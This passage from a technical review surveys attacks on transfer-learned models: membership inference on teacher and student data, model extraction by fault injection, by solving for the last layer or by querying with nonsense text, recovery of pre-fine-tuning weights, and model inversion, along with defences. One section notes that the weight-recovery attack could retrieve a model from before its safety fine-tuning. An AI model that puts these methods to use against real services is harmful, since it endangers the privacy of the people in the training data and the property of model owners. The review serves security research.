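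They pooled photographs of the same person instead of judging each photograph alone. Training pushes the teacher to give all of one person's photographs similar representations, so photographs of someone in the training set should cluster more tightly than photographs of someone outside it. They compared 200 people from the teacher's training set with 200 others, using 50 photographs of each person. The next table shows the AUC.

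| What the attacker sees | Photographs or pairs judged separately | Photographs pooled by person |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representations | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Distances between two photographs | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| A student's 20 confidence scores | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The attacker with an AUC of 0.71 sees the teacher's representations directly, so the figure to compare with Zou and colleagues' near-chance results is 0.62, though it measures inference about people rather than single records. The teacher had trained on all the photographs of members used in the experiment, so the results don't show whether an attacker with other photographs of the same people would succeed. The explanation is also somewhat uncertain. Distances between photographs were smaller for members, as expected, but Liew and Takahashi report that the raw representations varied more for members than for non-members.

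The same outputs can reveal facts about an input that the attacker never sees. Liew and Takahashi call this attribute inference. In their experiments, the attacker trains a classifier to predict a person's gender from the service's output. The classifier needed about 30 labelled examples to do better than chance with representations or confidence scores, and about 50 with distances. A service might ask users to upload representations instead of photographs to protect their privacy, but anyone who intercepted the representations could still infer gender. Attribute inference targets an input, as model inversion does, but the attacker learns one fact about the input instead of reconstructing it.

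Simple defences had mixed results against the pooled membership attack. Rounding every output to one significant figure did not lower the AUC. Random noise about as large as the outputs reduced the attack on the 20-person student to chance, but doing the same for the attack on representations took noise five times as large. Showing only the student's highest confidence score also brought the attack close to chance, but it hid how the student ranked the other people.

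### Testing each record separately

Abascal, Wu and colleagues had much more success with single records in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023). They write that nobody had studied attacks on a teacher's data through queries to a student, although Zou and colleagues had tried this three years earlier. The attacker in *TMI!* sees all the student's confidence scores and knows how the owners trained both models and what kind of data they used.

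The attack, transfer membership inference (TMI), imitates both stages of training. Abascal and colleagues trained 129 teachers, each on a random half of the teacher data, and built a student from each. They treated each student in turn as the target and used the other 128 as shadow models. For any record in the teacher data, about half of the shadow models came from teachers that had trained on it.

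LiRA normally uses the model's confidence in the correct label, but a student may have no such label. For example, one picture showed a dugong, a sea mammal that was not among the students' labels. Students whose teachers had trained on the picture were more confident in "elephant" and "platypus" than other students were, while confidence in "scissors" hardly differed. TMI therefore uses the whole confidence vector. The attacker queries each shadow model with eight slightly altered copies of the picture and trains a separate attack classifier for that picture on the results.

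| Teacher's data | Student's task | Layers trained for the student | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech 101 | Last only | 20.7% | 41.5% | 0.914 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech 101 | Last three blocks (96% of weights) | 7.7% | 20.6% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 broad categories of the same kinds of picture | Last only | 5.7% | 16.1% | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Last only | 2.0% | 8.0% | 0.684 |
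| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Last three blocks (90% of weights) | 1.1% | 4.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 37 breeds of cat and dog | All | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.55 |

The training method explains part of the disagreement with Zou and colleagues. They fine-tuned every layer before testing for teacher data, and tried freezing layers only when they tested for student data. In a frozen student, T is unchanged from the teacher's training, so the scores W·T(x) + b can carry traces of the teacher's records. Abascal and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.55 on their own fully fine-tuned student, the one for cats and dogs.

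However, that student's task was also the least like its teacher's, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the low figure. On the more similar Caltech 101 task, the attack still found a fifth of the members at 1% FPR after the owner retrained 96% of the weights. Abascal and colleagues say training more layers reduces the attack's success "slightly". This fits the AUC, which stayed comparable, but the TPR at 1% FPR fell by half.

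The strength of the attack matters too. An adaptation of LiRA that used only the student's most confident label did no better than chance on the cats and dogs. On Caltech 101, its TPR at 0.1% FPR was almost 15 times lower than TMI's. Liew and Takahashi's near-chance result for single photographs came from a student with frozen layers, which suggests that one attack classifier for all records can miss what a separate comparison for each record finds. Zou and colleagues also used a single classifier, trained with one shadow model. Their attack failed on the students they tested, but that doesn't show that students never leak teacher data.

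Abascal and colleagues also attacked students of Transformer-XL, a public language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The AUC was 0.67 for a student that sorted encyclopedia entries by topic and 0.59 for one that sorted questions from Yahoo Answers. This evidence is weaker because they lacked the resources to train their own language teachers, so all the shadow students shared the public one, and a single attack classifier judged every passage. As they describe it, they trained that classifier on the shadow students' outputs for the same passages they later tested, with the correct membership labels, so some of its success may come from recognizing the passages.

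An attacker who can query the teacher does better by attacking it directly than by going through the student. LiRA run on the Tiny ImageNet teachers reached a TPR of 60.1% at 1% FPR. Attacking through the student therefore matters most when the teacher is hidden, for example when a company fine-tunes a private teacher for its customers and lets them use only the fine-tuned model.

### A simplified model with two averages

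To explain why a student might reveal its teacher's data, Abascal and colleagues replace both models with averages. The teacher's data are n points in d dimensions, scattered around a mean μ. The student's are m points, usually far fewer, around a different mean, μ + ν. The owner wants to estimate the student's mean but has little data, so the owner publishes a mixture of the two sample averages, x̄ and ȳ:

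μ̂ = αx̄ + (1 − α)ȳ

The weight α stands for how much of the teacher survives in the student. To test whether a point c was in the teacher's data, the attacker calculates

z = (μ̂ − E[μ̂])·(c − μ)

where E[μ̂] is the value μ̂ would have on average over many samples. If c was not in the data, its random deviation from μ has nothing to do with the random deviation in μ̂, and z averages zero. If c was in the data, it pulled μ̂ slightly towards itself, and z averages αd/n. The random spread of z is about √(d(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m)), so the attack works when αd/n is large by comparison.

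An owner who wants the most accurate estimate should choose a large α when the two means are close and a small one when they are far apart. In an example with 12,000 dimensions, the best α is about 0.77 when the means are 5 apart, which gives the attacker an AUC of 0.96. When the means are 10 apart, the best α is 0.51 and the AUC is 0.78. The owner therefore leaks more about the teacher's data when the teacher is more useful. This matches the experiments, where the attack did better on the 20 broad categories than on CIFAR-10, which is less like the teacher's task.

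The size of the teacher's dataset also matters. The two AUCs in the example correspond to a teacher with about 1,000 records and a student with about 100. With a million teacher records and means 5 apart, the same formula gives an AUC of 0.501. This doesn't prove that large teachers are safe, because neural networks can memorize unusual records and an average can't. But Abascal and colleagues trained each image teacher on only 25,000 or 50,000 pictures, and the attack may work less well on a student whose teacher trained on millions.

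### Attackers who have the weights

The attackers described so far see only a model's outputs. *TransMIA* (Hidano, Murakami and Kawamoto, 2020), the membership-inference study in Ye and colleagues' classification, considers an attacker who also has the layers that the student's owner copied from the teacher. In its scenario, a large company gives most of its teacher to a small company, which leaks those layers. The large company keeps the final layers secret but lets the public query the complete teacher. The attacker uses the leaked layers to learn about the teacher's training data, and so needs access to both companies' models. In TMI, the attacker has access only to the student.

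The leaked layers help an attacker who has little data for training shadow models. Hidano and colleagues start each shadow model from these layers, so the attacker benefits from transfer learning just as the small company does. They tested this on teachers that classified 100 kinds of object or 100 people. When the attacker froze the leaked layers, 300 pictures per shadow model were enough to beat the accuracy and precision of a conventional attack that used 5,000. Fine-tuning the leaked layers worked less well on the objects, because the shadow models overfitted to their few pictures and stopped resembling the teacher.

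Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, 2024) infer membership in the teacher's data without querying the teacher. Their attacker has white-box access to the student and compares its hidden-layer representations with those of a shadow student. The attacker uses the differences both to improve the shadow and to decide whether a record was in the teacher's data. They report that teacher data was still susceptible across four datasets. This is further evidence against Zou and colleagues' broad conclusion, although Zou and colleagues' attacker saw only the student's outputs.

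### The student's own records

For most owners of a student, the records at risk are the ones they collected themselves. Bai and colleagues compared eight attacks on such records, using students of two image teachers. The simplest flags a record if the student's error on it is below a fixed threshold, while more elaborate ones use shadow models. LiRA was the strongest in most of their experiments, and attacks with shadow models were generally stronger and more consistent than those without. An owner who tests a student with only a weak attack could therefore underestimate the risk.

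The main exception was PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of tissue images. When the student had many training examples per class, the inverse Hessian attack did considerably better than LiRA. This attack estimates how the student's weights would have differed without the record being tested, which requires the weights and every other record in the training set. Few outsiders would have both, so the result is better evidence of how much information the weights contain than of what a typical attacker could do.

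Most of the attacks that relied on the student's scores generally became less effective as the number of training examples per class grew. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, express this decline as a power law:

log(TPR − FPR) = −β_S log S − β₀

S is the number of examples per class, and TPR − FPR is the attacker's advantage over guessing at a fixed FPR. The constant β_S describes how fast the advantage falls, and β₀ describes where it starts.

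They derive the law from a simplified student that represents each class by the average of its S training examples and scores a new record by its similarity to that average. One record contributes 1/S of the average, so including it shifts its own score by an amount proportional to 1/S. The score also varies randomly with the choice of the other examples, by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The attacker must detect the shift against this variation, and the ratio of shift to variation is proportional to 1/√S. When the ratio is small, the attacker's advantage is proportional to it, so β_S = 1/2. An owner then needs four times as many examples per class to halve the advantage.

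Suppose an attack on a student with 256 examples per class has a TPR of 26% at 10% FPR, an advantage of 16 percentage points. Under the law, with 4,096 examples per class, 16 times as many, the advantage would fall to a quarter of that, or 4 points, giving a TPR of 14%. To reduce the advantage to one point, the owner would need about 66,000 examples per class.

Tobaben and colleagues also found a power law in experiments on real students, using many image datasets. They mainly tested students that had only the last layer trained, on top of a frozen vision transformer.

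These students also show that freezing every copied layer doesn't protect the student's data, contrary to Zou and colleagues' explanation of their result with all five blocks frozen. The simplified student's formula has the form W·T(x) + b without the biases, and the training records leak through W.

The law implies that student models trained on few examples per class are the most exposed to membership inference. This is a problem for a small hospital, which uses transfer learning because it has few X-rays. Fine-tuning on a few dozen images may produce an accurate classifier, but each image then has a large influence on the classifier.

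Averages also understate the risk to the most vulnerable patients. In the simplified model, a record that lies far from the rest of its class, as an X-ray with a rare implant might, shifts its own score more. If the shift is ten times the usual, the owner needs 100 times as many examples to reduce the attacker's advantage to the same level. In experiments on real student models, Tobaben and colleagues found that the advantage also fell for highly vulnerable records, but more slowly for the single most vulnerable one. Extrapolating from these results, they conclude that adequately protecting the most vulnerable records would require an extremely large dataset.

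### Differential privacy during fine-tuning

Owners who can't collect that much data can limit each record's influence directly. A training method M satisfies differential privacy if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible models,

P[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε P[M(X′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If E is the set of models that would lead an attacker to flag the record, the differential privacy inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 0.1% can have a TPR of at most about 0.17%, where guessing would give 0.1%. The bound holds for every record, including the most unusual, even if the attacker knows all the others. The usual method for achieving it is DP-SGD, which caps the effect of each record on every training step and adds random noise.

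If the owner applies DP-SGD only while fine-tuning, the guarantee covers only the student's data. Abascal and colleagues showed this by training the last layer of a student with ε = 0.5 on the 20 broad categories and running TMI on the teacher's data. The TPR at 0.1% FPR was 3.3%, compared with 5.7% without differential privacy. They attribute the small decrease to the student's lower accuracy. The noise affected only W and b, so the frozen T kept what it had learned from the teacher's records.

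The protection is also incomplete for people whose records are in both training sets. Abascal and colleagues added about 1,000 of the teacher's training records to the student's data and again fine-tuned with DP-SGD. The table compares TMI's TPR on those records with the maximum that differential privacy would allow if it covered both stages.

| ε during fine-tuning | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Maximum if both stages were private | TPR at 1% FPR | Maximum if both stages were private |
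|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.16% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | 4.2% | 0.27% | 12.6% | 2.7% |

Abascal and colleagues call this fine-tuning "blatantly non-private", but their results don't contradict the privacy guarantee, which compares two students of the same teacher, one fine-tuned with the record and one without it. The guarantee doesn't cover any effect the record already had on the teacher. A patient who hears that a hospital trained its student with ε = 0.5 could easily think the guarantee covers every use of their X-ray, but they would be wrong if the teacher had trained on the same image.

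To protect the teacher's records, its developer would have to use differential privacy too. Abascal and colleagues cite earlier work in which DP-SGD with ε = 8 reduced LiRA to an AUC of 0.5 when the attacker queried the private model directly. An ε of 8 formally guarantees almost nothing, since e⁸ is about 3,000 and the inequality would permit a TPR of 100% at 0.1% FPR. Hidano and colleagues cite a less reassuring study, in which deep learning needed an ε of at least 4 to stay accurate and was then vulnerable to membership inference.

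## Experiments that copy a model or its weights: model extraction

An attacker who extracts a model may want its exact weights or only a copy that behaves like it. Researchers judge recovered weights by their error. They judge a copy's behaviour by its accuracy and its agreement with the victim, which is the share of inputs to which both give the same label, right or wrong. Two models that are each 93% accurate can disagree on up to 14% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. A company that wants to sell a rival X-ray classifier needs accuracy, while an attacker who wants to rehearse other attacks on the copy needs agreement. The strictest standard of behaviour is functional equivalence, which requires the copy to give the same output as the victim for every possible input.

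### Flipping signs on the device

The only study in Ye and colleagues' extraction category is *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020). Its attacker buys a few devices that run a student and wants to clone the student without paying for licences. The owner froze every layer copied from a public teacher, so only W and b are secret. The attacker runs the student normally on a known input, then runs it again while injecting a fault that flips the sign of one weight. Computers store a number's sign in a single bit, so flipping that bit turns 1 into −1. The attacker can then calculate the weight w from the change in the confidence score:

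w = (1/2t) × ln[(1/z̃ − 1) / (1/z − 1)]

Here t is the value in the internal representation that w multiplies, z is the normal confidence score for the class, and z̃ is the score with the fault. For a bias, t is 1.

In the flower classifier, the daisy picture has the representation (2, 1), the first daisy weight is 1, and the daisy confidence is 0.7311. Flipping that weight's sign lowers the daisy score from 1.5 to −2.5 and the confidence to 0.0474. The two terms in the formula are then 20.1 and 0.368. The logarithm of their ratio is 4, and dividing it by 2×2 gives the correct weight, 1.

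Queries alone can't recover exact weights, because adding 5 to all four weights leaves every confidence vector unchanged. A fault that flips the first weight's sign distinguishes the two versions, because it lowers the daisy score by 4 if the weight is 1 and by 24 if it is 6.

The attack needs one fault for each weight and bias, so a hospital's two-class student with 1,000 values in its representation would require 2,002 faults. Breier and colleagues tested it on eleven public image networks, each with a new last layer for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The error in the recovered weights was at most 10⁻¹³, which they attribute to the limits of 64-bit arithmetic.

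However, they modelled the faults in software. On hardware, they only recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller running a small network. Each multiplication was visible in the recording, so an attacker could time a fault to hit one of them. The study therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show that anyone could flip the right bit 20,490 times, as the ResNet-50 student would require. Lasers can flip individual bits, but the attacker has to open the chip's packaging first.

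The benefit of exact weights is also doubtful. Breier and colleagues rightly argue that a copy made for accuracy alone may have different adversarial examples from the victim, but a functionally equivalent copy has the same ones. They also found that weights correct to two decimal places gave the same test accuracy as the originals in every network.

The paper lists several countermeasures from earlier work on protecting chips. Repeating each calculation and comparing the results forces the attacker to inject the same fault every time, but each repetition takes as long as the original calculation. Encoding the data to detect errors takes about 75% more time and roughly 65,000% more memory. A sensor on the chip adds only 1.1% to its area, and in earlier tests such sensors detected 97% of laser faults and all electromagnetic ones. These figures come from an overview of faults that make a processor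 skip an instruction, so they may not apply to faults that flip signs. The model's owner could also withhold the confidence scores, which the attacker needs to use the formula.

### Solving for the last layer

Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, recover the student's last layer using only queries. The attacker knows the public encoder, so can compute the representation T(x) of every input x sent to the student. If the student returns raw scores, each query gives one linear equation per class. If T(x) has d values, each class has d weights and one bias to find, and the same d + 1 queries work for all classes.

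In the flower classifier, d = 2, so three pictures are enough:

| Representation | Daisy score | Tulip score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

The equations for daisy are

2w₁ + w₂ + b = 1.5
w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 0
w₁ + w₂ + b = 0.5

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives w₁ = 1, and subtracting it from the second gives w₂ = −0.5, so b = 0. The same steps with the tulip scores give weights (−0.5, 1) and bias 0.5, so the attacker has all six of the owner's numbers.

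The three representations must not lie on one straight line. If the third were (3, 0), its equation would follow from the other two. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove that randomly distributed representations avoid this problem with probability 1, so the attacker doesn't have to design special inputs. BERT-base, a public text encoder, outputs 768 values, so 769 queries suffice in theory.

Most services return confidence scores instead of raw scores, but this makes little difference because the logarithms of two confidence scores differ by exactly as much as the raw scores do. The attacker can set the daisy row and bias to zero and solve for the difference between the classes, which gives a tulip row of (−1.5, 1.5) and a bias of 0.5. The copy gives the same confidence vector as the owner's model for every picture, although its weights are different. The attacker in *SNIFF* could therefore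 make a functionally equivalent clone without injecting any faults, provided the device returns precise confidence scores, which the fault attack also needs.

An attacker can still learn something about the last layer without a public teacher. *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024) reports recovering the whole final projection matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The recovery is only "up to symmetries", meaning that many different matrices fit the outputs equally well. In transfer learning, the attacker knows the encoder's output, which removes most of this ambiguity.

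### Rounding, missing scores and trained layers

Rounding the confidence scores introduces errors into the equations. The tulip scores for the three pictures are 0.269, 0.881 and 0.622. If the service rounds them to two decimal places, the attacker gets a tulip row of (−1.48, 1.50) and a bias of 0.47, which is still very close. With one decimal place, the row is (−1.25, 1.79) and the bias is −0.13. A score rounded to 0 or 1 can't be used in this calculation because one of the two classes then has a score of 0, whose logarithm is infinite.

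Small errors can grow when the representation has hundreds of values, because inputs with similar representations give nearly the same equation. An attacker can compensate by sending more queries than necessary and finding the weights that best fit all the answers. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did this even without deliberate rounding, because ordinary computer arithmetic is imprecise. They expect rounding or added noise to be an effective defence but leave testing to future work.

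If the service returns only labels, each answer gives an inequality. The label "tulip" means only that −1.5t₁ + 1.5t₂ + 0.5 is positive, where t₁ and t₂ are the two values in the representation. Doubling all three coefficients leaves every label unchanged, so labels can't determine the confidence scores, however many queries the attacker sends. Labels can still narrow down the boundary between the classes. Research on recovering weights from labels alone continues, for example in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

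Training the copied layers weakens the attack more, because the T(x) that the attacker computes no longer matches the student's. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured this effect on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2) and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI).

| Task | Encoder | Frozen student's accuracy | Agreement | Fine-tuned student's accuracy | Agreement |
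|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 75% | 100% | 91% | 83% |
| SST-2 | BERT-small | 70% | 100% | 87% | 79% |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 43% | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI | BERT-small | 45% | 100% | 77% | 44% |

The attack copied the frozen students perfectly, but those students scored only 43% and 45% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%, so they were of little value to an attacker. Frozen encoders have improved since 2021, at least for images, so the attack now threatens more valuable students. Agreement between the extracted model and the student fell as the owner used a higher learning rate for the layers copied from the teacher. This fits Chin and colleagues' finding that an owner is better protected the further training moves the student from its teacher.

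The attacker's queries can look like normal use. Querying the fine-tuned BERT-base student for SST-2 with 1,536 genuine sentences produced a copy with 81% agreement on the task, while the same number of random strings produced one with 63%. A defence that looks for unusual queries would therefore miss the more effective attack.

*Gecko* (2026) describes a system with a private one-layer head on a public image encoder, and tests whether the public parts help an attacker copy the target. The attacker sends 6,400 ImageNet pictures and trains a copy on the returned confidence vectors. The target is 95.48% accurate on Caltech101. A copy reaches 85.71% when all its layers can change, but only 55.81% when the whole public encoder stays frozen. Using the exact encoder seems to hurt the attacker in this test, which trains the head gradually instead of solving for it. If the head is linear and the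 confidence scores are precise, an attacker can solve for it with only one more query than the encoder has output values. The 55.81% is therefore a result for one method of copying, and other methods may do better.

### Copying fine-tuned models with nonsense

An attacker can also train a copy on the victim's answers, without solving any equations. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, did this to student models made by fine-tuning every layer of BERT-large. The attacker has none of the victim's training data, so they query the victim with either random words or text from Wikipedia, then fine-tune a public BERT model on the queries and answers.

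Some tasks need slightly more structured inputs. For MNLI, the attacker makes the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. For question answering, the attacker draws random words from the passage, puts a word such as "what" in front and adds a question mark. The resulting question is nonsense even when the passage comes from Wikipedia.

The table gives each copy's accuracy and then its agreement with the victim. In SQuAD, the model finds an answer in a passage, and the figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

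| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim's accuracy | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | – | 66.8% / 72.5% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% / 84.7% |

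The costs are estimates based on Google's prices for comparable services. On SST-2, a tenth of the Wikipedia queries, costing about $6, still produced a copy with 89.6% accuracy. On BoolQ, queries made of random words failed completely, and the cheaper Wikipedia copy did only a little better than the 62.1% accuracy from always giving the more common answer.

These copies are accurate but far from functionally equivalent to their victims. On new random-word questions in the SQuAD format, the copy trained on random words agreed with its victim at only 50.5 F1. The victim's answers to nonsense are partly accidental. When Krishna and colleagues trained five victims that differed only in their random starting conditions, they agreed with one another at 90.4 F1 on real questions but only 41.2 on random words. Nonsense queries on which the five victims agreed made better training data than the others.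 People could make little sense of these queries, and matched the victims' unanimous answers only 22% or 23% of the time.

The attacker's own pretrained model matters a great deal. Krishna and colleagues tried attackers with different starting models against a BERT-large victim on SQuAD:

| Attacker's starting model | Trained on the real questions | Trained on Wikipedia queries |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large, another pretrained model | 92.8 | 89.2 |
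| BERT-large | 90.6 | 86.1 |
| QANet, with pretrained word representations only | 79.5 | 58.9 |
| QANet, with no pretraining | 70.3 | 54.0 |

QANet lost about 21 points when the attacker replaced real questions with nonsense, while BERT-large lost 4.5. A pretrained model already represents language well, so the attacker mainly has to teach it the task. Pretraining may not explain the whole gap, because QANet is also a different and smaller network. But QANet's good result with real questions shows that it had enough capacity to learn the task.

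The attacker can use a different teacher from the victim's. An attacker using XLNet-large, the stronger model, copied a BERT-large victim better than one using BERT-large. On MNLI, an attacker using BERT-large copied a BERT-base victim slightly better than one using BERT-base (76.3% against 75.7%). Hiding the teacher's identity is therefore a weak defence against this attack, although the algebraic attack does need the right encoder.

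Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues combined the two methods. Their attacker trains a copy as Krishna and colleagues did, then discards its last layer and solves for a new one using the copy's encoder and the answers already collected. With between 6,734 and 39,270 queries, depending on the task, replacing the layer improved accuracy in nearly all of 18 tests, by up to three percentage points. With 1,536 queries or fewer, it often made the copy worse, probably because the copied encoder was still too inaccurate.

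Both studies predate Ye and colleagues' paper, but its extraction category includes neither. Later work extends copying to general language models. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources. Similar performance is a looser goal than agreement with the original model's answers, because the copy can give different answers that are just as good.

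### Stopping or tracing a copy

Withholding confidence scores blocks the algebraic attack in its basic form but barely lowers the accuracy of trained copies. When Krishna and colleagues gave their attacker only labels, the copy's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.1% on MNLI and from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST-2.

They also tested a detector for nonsense queries, so that the service can return random answers to them. They trained it on genuine inputs and Wikipedia-based queries. It was about 99% accurate on both Wikipedia-based and random-word queries, but on MNLI its accuracy fell to 87.4% for genuine sentences with the words shuffled. An attacker could look for a kind of nonsense that the detector misses, or send real text, which is easy to find for a task like SST-2. If the detector is too strict, honest customers with unusual inputs would also get random answers.

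A similar defence lets the victim model label a question unanswerable. A victim trained this way rejected 97.2% of random-word questions and 78.6% of Wikipedia-based ones. The resulting copies scored 48.8 and 64.3 F1 respectively, compared with 80.4 for the victim. However, the attacker can see which queries the victim rejected and remove some of them from the copy's training data.

Watermarking can help an owner prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. The service gives a wrong answer to a random 0.1% of queries and keeps a record of them. On MNLI, a copy trained on the service's answers repeated 52.8% of the wrong ones after three passes through the data and 87.2% after ten. A copy made without watermarks gave those wrong answers 2.8% of the time. Watermarking hardly changed the copy's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

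The owner can check for a watermark only by querying the suspected copy, so the method doesn't work if the thief keeps the copy private. Krishna and colleagues also suggest ways to remove the watermark, such as extracting the copy a second time with different queries. A simpler way is for the copy to return random answers to any input that exactly matches an earlier query.

Zhao and colleagues describe the defences as fragmented, which makes it hard for model owners to choose one for their circumstances. They add that researchers can't yet determine from theory how far an attacker with given constraints could get. An owner can therefore test a defence against known attacks but has no general bound on extraction like the one differential privacy gives for membership inference.

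### Recovering a teacher from its students

Sometimes a developer keeps the teacher secret but publishes the students. For example, it might train a language model, fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests, and publish only the fine-tuned versions. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that an attacker can recover the teacher's weights if the developer used LoRA and published several students of the same teacher.

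With LoRA, a student's weight matrix is W′ = W + M, where W is now the teacher's matrix and M is the product of the two small trained ones. The rank of M, r, is at most the number of columns in the first of these. The attacker sees only W′. One student isn't enough, since subtracting any matrix of rank r from W′ gives another possible teacher. With several students, the attacker looks for a single W that leaves a low-rank remainder in every one of them, by minimising

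Σ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank at most r

The method, Spectral DeTuning, works on each layer separately:

1. Average the students' matrices to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract this estimate from each student's matrix, and take the closest matrix of rank r to the remainder as that student's M.
3. Subtract each M from its student's matrix, and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
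4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

The attacker needs no training data and never has to run the model. Starting with a low rank and raising it gradually makes the method more reliable. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, over 95% of layers reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less with this schedule, compared with under 40% without it.

The next table gives the error on a logarithmic scale, averaged over layers. A value of −16 means a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶, so a typical weight is wrong by about 10⁻⁸.

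| Teacher | Students used | One student's error | Error after simple averaging | Error after Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, students trained on conversations | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, students trained on preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

A logarithmic average can look good even when a few layers are recovered badly, so Horwitz and colleagues also compared the pictures the models produced. On a scale where 0 means identical, pictures from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the original teacher's by 0.009, and pictures from a student differed by 0.514. This test used students that other people had published on the website civitai.

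The attacker doesn't need to know the ranks. The difference between two students' matrices has a rank no higher than the sum of the two students' ranks. By comparing all the pairs, Horwitz and colleagues worked out the ranks correctly in hundreds of combinations. The comparison also identifies a student of a different teacher, because its difference from the others has full rank.

All three teachers in these tests were already public, which let Horwitz and colleagues check their results. In early 2024, they knew of no developer who had published several LoRA versions of a model to keep an unsafe original secret. The attack doesn't cover full fine-tuning, where the change to each matrix need not have low rank. A developer can avoid it by fine-tuning all the weights or by publishing only one student.

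Copying an adapter from a student's published weights is much easier when the teacher is public. The attacker subtracts the teacher's weights W from the student's merged weights W′ to get the adapter M. An owner who wants to protect an adapter has to keep both the adapter and the merged weights secret, or encrypt them.

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against Spectral DeTuning. *LoREnc* (2026) has since proposed one that encrypts foundation models and their adapters, and tested it against this attack. The recovered weights stayed far from the originals even when the attacker collected many adapters. Two simpler versions failed, one with a random key and one with a key taken from the adapter alone. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the defence added 0.19% to the number of parameters and 0.40% to the computation. It also added 0.22% to the running time, measured only on the middle part of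 the network because the test device had too little memory for the rest. Encryption can't protect student models that people have already downloaded unencrypted.

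## Experiments that reconstruct data: model inversion

Model inversion tries to reconstruct data, so unlike membership inference, it doesn't require the attacker to have that data already. Researchers use the term for attacks with three different aims, and a student model that resists one kind may still be vulnerable to another.

### Three aims under one name

Input reconstruction means recovering the specific input that produced a given output, such as recovering a patient's X-ray from the confidence vector that a hospital's student model produced for it. Ye and colleagues try to do this.

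Class reconstruction produces a picture typical of one class. When each class is a person, a good result shows that person's face but need not match any particular photograph. *Model Inversion Robustness* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence against this kind of attack. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) tests how well that defence and others work.

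Training-data reconstruction recovers actual records from the training set. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) do this to student models with frozen layers in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, as do Maciazek and Allison (2025) in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*.

| Study | Aim | What the attacker gets from the student | What else the attacker holds |
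|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Input reconstruction | The confidence vector for the input | The teacher's weights, up to ten samples per class and, in one method, the teacher's data |
| Ho and colleagues; Smith and colleagues | Class reconstruction | Mostly the weights | A generator of similar pictures, trained on public data |
| Oz and colleagues | Training-data reconstruction | The weights of the trained head | The public encoder |
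| Maciazek and Allison | Training-data reconstruction | The weights | The training method, the number of training records and similar data |

These papers use the term "model inversion" inconsistently. Maciazek and Allison use it to mean input reconstruction, and say their own problem is different. Oz and colleagues use it for class reconstruction and also for the step of their own attack that turns an internal representation back into a picture. A search for "model inversion" alone could therefore miss work that matters to the same hospital.

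The flower classifier shows why input reconstruction is difficult. Even an attacker who knew W and b could learn from the confidence vector (0.73, 0.27) only that the first value in the representation is larger than the second by 1. The representations (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 0) all fit, and many pictures may share each of them. The attacker has to fill in the rest from outside knowledge of what such pictures usually look like.

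### Inverting a student without querying it

Ye and colleagues assume an attacker who has white-box access to the teacher and knows how the owner trained the student from it. The attacker can't query the student, but sees the student's confidence vectors for the inputs to be reconstructed and has a few samples of each class from the same distribution as the student's training data. Ye and colleagues state a limit of fewer than ten samples per class, but use exactly ten in their main experiments.

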